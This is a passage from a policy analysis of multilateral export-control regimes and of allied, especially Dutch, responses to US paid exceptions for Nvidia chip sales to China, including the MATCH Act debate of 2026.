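One government's refusal does not bind the others. If the Netherlands refuses to sell a listed laser to a Chinese firm in March 2024 and Germany licenses an essentially identical sale in January 2026, Germany has to tell the other members within 60 days of its approval, by which time the laser may already be in China. If Germany instead approves the sale in April 2027, more than three years after the Dutch refusal, it does not have to notify them at all. The founding text requires only notification, although Casey describes the rule as a duty to consult before approving the sale.

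Wassenaar has no equivalent of CoCom's exception procedure because no member can veto another member's sale. The United States also does not have to report its H200 approvals to the other members, because it adopted its chip control outside Wassenaar.

Members can still block changes to the lists, because these require consensus. Russia can therefore stop the 41 other governments from adding a new technology, but the Netherlands has no vote on an American sale it dislikes.

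### Russia's veto and the controls of 2024

Wassenaar was slow to add controls even before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. CSIS found that members usually get one chance a year to add an item, and an addition can take up to three years in favourable circumstances. The founding rules also forbid directing the arrangement against any state, which rules out a control aimed at China. Since the invasion, according to the European Commission, Russia has blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

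Wassenaar Arrangement members still agree on smaller changes. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. Members also dropped controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. None of the changes listed in the statement concerns advanced chips or quantum computers.

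Like-minded governments got around the veto by putting the blocked items on their national lists. Spain began requiring licences for quantum computers with more than 34 qubits and sufficiently low error rates. Britain and Canada adopted matching controls in 2024. That July, Germany added equipment for inspecting and etching chips, and German officials told CSIS they did this to align with the American rules. In October, the Dutch government announced controls on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing technology.

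By then American and European officials had spent months discussing whether to exclude Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or work without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls. They have mostly done the latter. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that in 2025 the EU and a growing number of states adopted controls that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not agree on. It also reports no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes.

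These parallel controls show that allies could tighten together without a binding agreement, and the allies did so before the United States sold its first paid exception in August 2025. But the controls were an easy test of allied willingness. Few companies were exporting quantum computers to China, so S, the value of the sales an ally gives up in the earlier model, was close to zero. Chipmaking equipment is a harder test because China was buying so much of it.

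### What the Netherlands and Japan held back, and what they went on selling

American pressure on the Netherlands began well before the 2022 chip controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders to restrict exports of ASML's most advanced machines by showing them classified intelligence. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry argued that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons one day. The ministry also noted the United States' "emphatic appeal".

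After talks with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments announced broader controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch controls in September, and Chinese firms stocked up in the meantime. According to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

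The Netherlands and Japan later expanded their controls. In September 2024 the Netherlands required licences for less advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The United States had been restricting some of these through its extraterritorial rule since the previous autumn, so the Dutch control also returned decisions about ASML's exports to the Dutch government. In January 2025 the Dutch government added measuring and testing equipment, with effect from April, and Japan also updated its controls that month.

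The allied rules still left gaps that the American ones had closed. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, identified three of them for the Senate in February 2023:

- Dutch and Japanese citizens could go on helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.
- Neither country would adopt an equivalent of the Entity List.
- Neither would have special controls on helping China to build its own chipmaking equipment.

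Wolf concluded that Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell China things that their American competitors could not.

Japan and the Netherlands also reviewed applications less strictly than the United States. Japan reportedly did not apply a presumption of denial to its equipment, whereas American officials generally did to controlled chips for China. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, described Dutch policy as "country-neutral", with officials judging each application on its facts. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

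Companies can also avoid a purely national export control by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their Korean subsidiaries. Japan could not stop them because it had no extraterritorial rule. Moving a lithography supply chain would be much harder than moving a chemical plant, so this loophole probably matters more for simpler tools and parts.

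In March 2024, American officials also asked Germany to block shipments to China of optical components made by Carl Zeiss, which ASML uses in its most advanced machines. The German government was reluctant. When the United States extended its own rule to Korean memory and chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it offered a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. An ally could therefore regain control of its firms' exports by copying the American rules.

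It is difficult to say how willing the allies were before the paid exceptions began, because American threats helped to bring the Dutch into line, but the Dutch defence ministry also had its own security reasons for a stricter policy. The gaps of 2023 and 2024 cannot be a response to the H20 or H200 sales, which came later.

### The waiver for India

The other regimes also leave sales decisions to national governments, but two of them set conditions that the United States found inconvenient. These are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exports of nuclear materials and equipment, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missiles and drones. Casey notes that neither gave members a CoCom-style veto over each other's sales.

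| Regime | Who decides on a sale | What members must agree on | How the United States made its exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–94 | All members, for embargoed goods | Lists and exceptions | Asked the committee |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1974 | Each government, under voluntary guidelines | Guidelines and waivers | Won a waiver for India in 2008 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, from 1987 | Each government, under voluntary guidelines | Guidelines and lists | Reinterpreted the guidelines in 2020 and 2025 |
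| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996 | Each government | Lists | Needed none |

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring "full-scope safeguards". A country without recognised nuclear weapons status had to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors before members would sell to it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), a Washington think tank, this effectively cut off India, Pakistan and Israel. None of the three had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without that status accept such inspections in return for access to nuclear trade.

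The Bush administration wanted to sell nuclear technology to India despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, as part of a strategic realignment aimed at China. The guidelines are voluntary, but Congress had made the group's consent a condition of the deal. On 6 September 2008, the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to allow nuclear trade with India. Nuclear policy analyst Sharon Squassoni wrote in *Missed Opportunity* (2008) that they had given in to "enormous pressure" from the president.

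The waiver was open to every supplier, so French, Russian and Japanese firms could compete with American ones for Indian business. In that respect the other members had more to gain from it than the Netherlands or Japan has from an H200 licence. But the members required little of India. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that they could have made India sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and did not.

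### China's reactors for Pakistan

China had joined the group in 2004, when it was already committed to building a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The other members accepted that project because the contract was older than China's membership. People present told Hibbs that China had said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors.

Pakistan asked China for two more reactors, but for several years China did not agree. *The Breach* (Hibbs, 2010) reports that China became willing to press the issue once American, French, Japanese and Russian firms were about to sell to India. In April 2010 Chinese officials said that political developments in South Asia, including the American deal with India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver, justified the sale (Nuclear Monitor's *China*). Pakistan was also demanding equal treatment.

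China followed the American example only in part. The United States had asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a waiver, but China never brought its reactor deal with Pakistan to the group, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* explains that the two governments instead presented the new reactors as a continuation of a 1985 nuclear accord.

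China would probably have failed to get a waiver if it had asked. In July 2010 an American official, Vann Van Diepen, told Congress that the United States would vote against one (The Washington Times, 2010). When several members asked China about its plans at that year's meeting, it gave only vague assurances that its exports would follow the guidelines. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that the other members could not agree on a response. By the spring of 2011, Pakistani officials were telling Hibbs that they had begun work on the foundations of the third reactor.

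The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2024) counts five Chinese reactor projects at Chashma. The United States accepts only the first two as consistent with China's commitments.

The strongest evidence that the waiver mattered is the change in China's behaviour. China held back from 2004 until its competitors were ready to enter the Indian market, and its officials then cited the waiver. They would have had no need to mention India if they had always meant to rely on the 1985 accord.

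But China had its own reasons to make the sale. Pakistan was an ally and an established customer, and China's nuclear industry was becoming more ambitious and less dependent on foreign suppliers. China could also have made the same legal argument about the old accord without the waiver. Beijing might therefore have sold the reactors a few years later anyway. The waiver more plausibly affected when China acted and how much criticism it expected, since Washington was badly placed to complain about nuclear sales to a country outside the NPT. Hibbs reported in 2010 that the Obama administration was leaning towards grudging acceptance, partly because it wanted Chinese help with Iran and North Korea.

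The damage did not spread to the whole regime. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on the most sensitive technology, for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, so that members would not sell it to states outside the NPT (Dawn). This may have irritated India, which had won its waiver only three years earlier. Members also became less willing to grant further favours. India's bid for full membership led to a stand-off at the group's 2016 meeting in Seoul. Sood notes in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* that China's position had shifted since 2008.

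Of all the cases since 1950, this case comes closest to one in which a leading state's exception prompted another state to break a shared rule. That state was China, a rival with its own client to supply. No American ally is known to have responded to the waiver by selling to a country it did not cover. The United States charged nobody for the waiver, so the case cannot show what effect a fee would have had.

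### Drones that stopped counting as missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments founded in 1987, applies its strictest rule, a strong presumption of denial, to exports of systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The rule was meant to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but it also covers large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which carries far more than 500 kilograms and flies for many hours.

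In the late 2010s the United States proposed a looser rule for slower drones, but the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration said it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. The Reaper flies at under 500. The new policy replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as the Commerce Department did for the H200 in 2026. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones as it does those of crewed fighter aircraft.

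The administration could do this without a vote because the regime, like Wassenaar, lets each member decide its own sales. The administration kept the text of the 500-kilogram rule but changed how American officials applied it. Other members could object but could not block the change.

Examples of other countries imitating the United States are hard to find here, partly because the United States was catching up with China. China, which is not a member but has agreed to follow the regime's guidelines, had been selling armed drones in the Middle East since the mid-2010s. Many carried less than 500 kilograms and so stayed below the strictest limit. American supporters of the change argued that under the old rule these customers were buying from China instead.

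Turkey is a better candidate because it has belonged to the regime since 1997. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, is too small for the strictest limit, and Turkish firms were selling it abroad before 2020. The larger Akinci carries more than a tonne, and its maker, Baykar, agreed in 2023 to sell it to Saudi Arabia. By then the American reinterpretation had made such a sale easier to defend.

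Turkey had other reasons to build and export the Akinci. The drone first flew in December 2019, seven months before the American announcement, and Baykar would have wanted foreign buyers for it regardless of American policy. Turkey had also invested in its own drones partly because the United States would not sell it armed ones. That refusal therefore helped create a new supplier, as American strictness had during the Cold War, when French firms took contracts that the United States had refused to license. The reinterpretation may have made it easier for Turkey to sell its largest drones, but there is no good evidence that it caused the sales.

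## Have allied governments changed course since the United States began selling licences?

The Netherlands appears to have left its controls on chipmaking equipment unchanged since July 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. The European Union and Malaysia have tightened theirs. But the Dutch government, with support from several EU states, is opposing an American bill that would force it to tighten its controls. Dutch ministers say they object to American control over Dutch exports and to the revenue ASML would lose. They made similar objections long before the United States charged for a licence, and their written answers to parliament do not mention Nvidia's sales.

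### A warning in July 2025

The week the administration reversed the H20 ban, Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington consultancy, warned that the decision would hurt the United States in talks with its allies. American officials had cited national security in asking the Dutch and Japanese to match American controls. Kaushik doubted that this argument would still work if "tomorrow we may decide to sell to China" to get a better trade deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*.

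When Kaushik gave his warning, Trump had not yet asked Nvidia for a share of its revenue. Kaushik was worried because the administration had approved the H20 chips in exchange for looser Chinese limits on exports of certain rare earths. His warning therefore applies to any government that uses its controls to bargain, whether or not it charges a fee. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, defended the approval, saying that the H20 was not state of the art and that China might already have equivalent chips. Kaushik answered that 2,700 H20s were enough to reach supercomputer performance.

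The Dutch are not known to have relaxed their controls on chipmaking machines since the American decision, though they could have used it as an excuse. Shortly before the decision, their foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, disclosed that China was again asking the Netherlands to relax its controls. David Sacks, a Trump aide, responded that keeping advanced chipmaking tools from China was "of paramount importance" (Gill, 2025, *Trump Aide David Sacks Warns Against Loosening ASML Export Curbs*). Within two weeks the United States was granting China relief on chips.

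The United States was threatening its allies before it began selling licences, so the sales cannot have started the pressure on them. In June 2025, while the H20 was still banned, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling". He raised the prospect of unilateral action if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not fall in line (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). American pressure has grown since, as one would expect if paid exceptions had made allies less willing to cooperate.

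### What each government did

The latest known change to the Dutch equipment controls took effect in April 2025. In May 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was still describing a "surgical" policy under which officials judge each application on its merits. Dutch and American officials agree on withholding the machines needed for the most advanced chips. They disagree about whether ASML may sell and service some less advanced machines, according to Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

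It is much harder to tell whether Dutch officials have enforced the rules differently. In January 2025 the Dutch government said it would leave most of ASML's sales out of its public figures on dual-use exports, so a more generous licensing policy might not show up there. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 33 per cent in 2025 to about 20 per cent in 2026. Stricter licensing could explain the fall, but so could fast-growing sales elsewhere or Chinese customers using machines they had stockpiled. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied the accusation, and nobody has published evidence for it.

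The Dutch government has also clashed with China over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It took control of the company in September 2025, about seven weeks after Trump announced the H20 fee, because it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch government suspended its order that November. Because it was protecting its own supply of chips, the episode is weak evidence of its support for American controls, but it suggests that the government was not moving closer to China.

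The European Commission's update to the EU's common list of dual-use goods took effect on 15 November 2025, three months after the H20 deal. It added quantum computers and some equipment for making and testing advanced chips. Several member states already controlled these items nationally, so the change mainly made the rules uniform. Officials had begun preparing it well before the deal.

The evidence for Asia is thinner, and governments there decided on much of the tightening before the American sales. In October 2025 Japan widened its "catch-all" rules, which cover unlisted goods that a buyer might use in conventional weapons, but it had decided on the change in April. In June 2025, a month before Washington reversed course on the H20, Taiwan required its companies to get permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC.

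South Korea had more reason than most to complain about unequal treatment. In August 2025, the month Nvidia agreed to pay its 15 per cent, the US Commerce Department said it would withdraw the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories. It later gave the two companies annual licences for 2026. Exceptions to export controls are supposed to relieve allied industry, but Washington made them less secure for Korean firms while opening them to Nvidia.

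### Policing diversion in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia matter, though neither is a treaty ally of the United States, because smugglers have used them to get Nvidia chips to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained restricted chips. The government believed the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors relied on the alleged lies because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such. In October 2025 Singapore's police said they were also investigating Megaspeed, a local data-centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

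Malaysia tightened its rules on 14 July 2025. Anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, has to notify the government at least 30 days ahead and obtain a permit. The rule followed reports that Washington was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia itself. It cannot have been a reaction to Nvidia's H20 licences, because Nvidia announced that same day that it expected to get them. In October, Malaysia also promised to align with American export controls as part of a trade agreement that limited American tariffs on its goods.

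Both governments acted under American pressure, so their actions show little about what they would do without it. The Bureau of Industry and Security was evidently not satisfied with the results, since its November 2026 rule on rented chips still treats both countries as diversion risks.

| Government | Change after mid-July 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No known change to equipment controls | Held |
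| European Union | Common list extended in November 2025 | Tightened |
| Japan | Wider catch-all rules in October 2025, settled in April | Tightened slightly |
| South Korea | No clear change | Unclear |
| Taiwan | Permits for Huawei and SMIC already in place from June 2025 | Unclear since |
| Singapore | Investigation of Megaspeed, and an earlier fraud case | Held or tightened |
| Malaysia | Permits for American AI chips, announced on 14 July 2025 | Tightened |

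Rule changes also lag behind a government's views, because a control can take a year or more to prepare. The governments most likely to be reacting to the H200 licences of 2026 may therefore not have changed their rules yet.

### Joining Pax Silica

In December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 sales, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that coordinate their chip and AI supply chains to reduce reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia joined. Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing its declaration. The Netherlands attended the launch but held off until 23 June 2026, when Sjoerdsma signed for it. Gore-Langton reports that the European Commission signed the same day, but Sterling and Alper wrote that the EU was expected to join later.

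The coalition gained members after the paid exceptions began. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that such exceptions drive allies away, but the Netherlands gave up very little by joining. The declaration deals with supply chains, and signing it did not oblige ASML to stop any sales to China. According to Gore-Langton, the Dutch cabinet also hoped that signing would make it look like a reliable security partner and so persuade Congress that ASML's existing restrictions were enough. Sjoerdsma had travelled to Washington that week mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act.

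### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), a set of written answers published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Sjoerdsma explained the original proposal. It would work roughly as follows:

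1. The US government would ask every ally that makes critical chipmaking equipment to adopt country-wide controls on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern.
2. Officials in those allied countries would apply a presumption of denial, where the Dutch now judge each application separately.
3. Companies would also need licences to maintain machines at certain Chinese factories, including machines they had already sold, and officials would normally refuse these too.
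4. Allies would have 150 days to comply. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to its companies' equipment.

If the period began on 1 January 2027, for example, the Netherlands would have until 31 May, and ASML could keep delivering machines under Dutch licences until then.

The maintenance provision may matter more than the ban on sales. The Dutch technology news site IO+ reports in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's technicians, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. More than 300 ASML systems operate in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per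 cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent.

*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an October article from IO+, puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That is roughly half of the $17.4 billion that the approved H200s would sell for at the price assumed earlier. A Dutch minister could make a striking comparison between the two figures, although the H200 figure is for one set of approvals and Nvidia may never deliver all of those chips.

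### The bill in December 2026

By June the MATCH Act had cleared a committee, but its supporters needed to attach it to a larger bill. They chose the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version of that bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and lawmakers were still negotiating the final text in the autumn.

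On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip into 2027 if lawmakers could not amend it in time, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. Later that day a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages containing a version of the act. Neither chamber had voted on that text when it came out, though the House could do so within days.

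Negotiators had softened the act, but Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He did not mention the 150-day deadline in the reported remarks. The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. That would only somewhat narrow the gap between what Washington does and what it asks of others, since the administration had not licensed Blackwell chips for China.

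Support for the bill grew after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang told lawmakers that he had not shared sensitive information. The scandal made Congress more determined to tighten all chip controls, including those on ASML, which was not involved.

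Congress wrote the MATCH Act, while the White House negotiated the paid exceptions. An ally can accuse the United States of inconsistency, but that charge would be hard to make against the many supporters of the bill who dislike both Nvidia's sales and ASML's.

### The refusal in The Hague and Brussels

The Dutch objections hardened over 2026. In June Sjoerdsma warned against "cooperation by force" and told the Dutch news agency ANP that export control works best when countries "cooperate out of conviction" (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November he told parliament that if Congress passed the act, the Dutch would ask the US administration "to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

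On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the US chip export control bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing" and said Europe's existing controls had no leakage. These remarks come from Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has an interest in publicising Western disagreements, but IO+ also reported that Šefčovič wanted allies to settle controls by consultation.

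Germany has its own companies to protect, including Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's main suppliers. Zeiss warned that the American measures would fall disproportionately on European firms. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December. Sjoerdsma then went from a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates to Washington for talks, a trip that The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) described as a last-minute effort.

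### Do the sales explain the refusal?

Sjoerdsma did not mention the H200 licences when he explained his opposition to the MATCH Act to parliament in May and June 2026. One would expect ministers to bring up American chip sales if these had changed Dutch thinking, although members of parliament had not asked him about the licences. In his answers of 12 May, he gave two main reasons for opposing the act: each country is responsible for its own export laws, and broad restrictions could hurt the revenue and market position of Dutch companies. He repeated them on 15 June in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026), where one of the questions was about unfair economic disadvantages for European companies.

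Ministers may have kept quiet for tactical reasons. The Dutch want the Trump administration to leave the act unenforced, and criticising the president's deal with Nvidia would not help their case. Ministers may also be franker in private, since the government refuses to disclose what it says to other countries.

IO+ reports that critics contrast the pressure on ASML with Nvidia's continuing sales to China. Paraphrasing Politico, it adds that two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, think selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology. It is not clear that either man had Nvidia in mind.

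ASML came closer to using the argument. In a written reply to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, ASML (2025) said that the machines it sends to China use old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. It added that China can buy advanced chips, for instance from Nvidia, as far as the American government allows. Complaints like this from industry could make it harder for an allied minister to refuse licences. However, ASML was defending its existing sales and did not ask for looser rules.

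Dutch objections from before July 2025 sound much like those of 2026. In January 2023 the trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said the Americans could not expect the Netherlands to "sign on the dotted line", according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* (2023). While Biden was president, CEPA, a Washington think tank, described Dutch resentment of perceived American bullying and reluctance to give up a major source of revenue.

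Dutch politicians also suspected commercial motives before the United States charged any fee. Two left-wing members asked in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)* (2024) whether the United States and its companies would profit from further restrictions on ASML. Two months later, another member asked in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president* (2024) how the government would stop ASML becoming a pawn in America's economic struggle with China. The minister, Reinette Klever, answered that both countries had security concerns and took their own decisions. The paid licences may since have given such suspicions better evidence.

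The Dutch response has changed more than the arguments:

| When | What Washington wanted | What the Netherlands did | American chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Controls like the American ones of October 2022 | Objected, then announced controls in March | Best chips banned, weaker copies legal |
| April 2024 | An end to servicing some machines in China | Required licences for two more types of machine in September | Weaker copies banned, H20 legal |
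| April to December 2026 | The MATCH Act's controls | Refused, and sought EU support | H200 licensed for a 25 per cent duty |

In the first two cases, the Dutch gave at least part of what Washington wanted within about five months. Fortune (2024) reported the second request as the Biden administration was sending a delegation to the Netherlands. In 2026, eight months passed without a concession. The difference is consistent with the theory that paid exceptions weaken cooperation, but other things had changed too. The MATCH Act would go much further than the earlier requests by ending most of ASML's Chinese business and replacing Dutch judgement with a presumption of denial. The Dutch may also be waiting to see whether it passes.

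Dutch relations with Washington had also soured for reasons unrelated to chip sales. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat. A Dutch government could well have become less accommodating after that even if Nvidia had sold nothing to China. Three episodes in one country are too few to separate the effect of the chip sales from that of other disputes reliably.

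The stronger evidence is that the Dutch kept the controls they already had. If they had concluded from the H200 licences that denying China advanced computing was pointless, they would have had an obvious reason to relax those controls, especially with Beijing asking. But the Dutch government has its own reasons for them, and it listed three in a December 2022 letter published by the Tweede Kamer: preventing unwanted uses such as military ones, avoiding strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. Nvidia's sales undermine the first reason but barely affect the third, so a government that wants to protect ASML's lead still has a reason to withhold the company's best machines.

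### The case for forcing allies to comply

Supporters of the MATCH Act can point to a poor record of voluntary cooperation. The 2023 controls came late and left gaps, so American companies lost business while China still got the equipment. The act would mainly stop shipments of ASML's older machines, which SMIC uses to make Huawei's AI chips. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, so Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, overstated what is new when he said the act would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" from China.

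On this view, allied consent is useful, but the United States can do without much of it. Almost every chipmaking tool uses American technology, so Washington can threaten the supplier directly. The Dutch government has partly conceded this. Klever told parliament in December 2024 that ASML has sites in the United States and is therefore partly bound by American rules. The bill's supporters can also cite Stan's observation that the Netherlands has mostly given in to American pressure. In the earlier model, an ally complies if the penalty exceeds its lost sales, even when the leader's own sales have made the control nearly worthless. Supporters could therefore accept everything Kaushik said about lost credibility and still expect the machines to stay out of China.

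The penalty only works if the ally expects Washington to impose it. An administration that has let Nvidia pay for an exception might also let a European government bargain for one, and Sjoerdsma's plan to ask that the act not be enforced shows that the Dutch see some room for this. Suppose an ally stands to lose sales worth 4 if it complies and faces a penalty of 4 if it doesn't. It complies even if it sees no benefit in the control. If it thinks there is an even chance that Washington will waive the penalty, the expected penalty is only 2, and the ally complies only if it values what remains of the control at 2 or more. Such doubt may be the most important way that paid exceptions weaken enforcement, though no Dutch official is known to have reasoned like this. The Battle Act failed to deter major allies for a similar reason, because presidents could always waive its penalties.

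ASML would be in the worst position if the threat were real. A Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, and China has announced a list of organisations that help apply such laws. A company that stopped servicing machines in Shanghai to satisfy Washington could be added to that list. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that EU law offers some protection against other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not say whether the Netherlands would use it. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments backed their companies against a similar American order, and Washington withdrew it within five months.

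## Do licensed sales keep China dependent on American chips?

Licensed sales have so far done little to keep China dependent on American chips, mainly because Beijing has let so few in. Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold less than $3.3 billion of H200s under licence up to late October 2026, and it had stopped shipping them by mid-November. Chinese companies still badly want Nvidia's products, but they did before Washington charged for licences, and their government is spending heavily to replace them.

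### The case for selling

Jensen Huang and David Sacks defended the H200 sales as a way to profit from an ageing chip while keeping Chinese companies tied to American technology. Wang and Delach call this policy "strategic obsolescence" in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of Chinese commentary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under it, the United States keeps its best chips and sells China ones that are two generations older. Nvidia and the Treasury share the money, and Chinese developers go on building with American software.

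*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues partly that when Nvidia cannot sell in China, its customers there turn to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which then have more to spend on improving their products. When Nvidia can sell, the money pays for American research instead. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, made a similar point to investors in August 2025, saying that "[e]very licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025).

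The other part concerns software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a proprietary platform with a large stock of ready-made code, while Huawei's chips use CANN. A company that buys H200s writes more CUDA code, which it would have to rewrite and retest if it later moved to Huawei. If it stays with Nvidia, Huawei loses both the sale and the experience of fixing a demanding customer's problems. ITIF thinks developers who have switched may not want to switch back, so the time to keep them is limited.

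ITIF says that China does not need H200s because it has spare computing capacity, but also that Chinese companies' strong demand for H200s gives the United States an opportunity. These claims are hard to reconcile, and demand seems the better evidence of whether China needs the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

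### What the fee does to price and demand

ITIF supports the sales but opposes the 25 per cent fee. A seller who wants customers to depend on a product usually makes it cheap, and the fee tends to raise the price. If Nvidia passed the whole fee on to buyers, and the value it declares to customs rose with the price, the $30,000 chip assumed earlier would cost $40,000, a third more, while the price of a Huawei chip stayed the same.

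How many Chinese companies buy weakened American chips depends on what else they can get. In 2025 they avoided Nvidia's RTX 6000D, a chip weakened to meet American limits, because they thought it was overpriced for its performance, according to Kwon's Korean news report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026). A year later computing was scarcer, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of the similar RTX PRO 5500 at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

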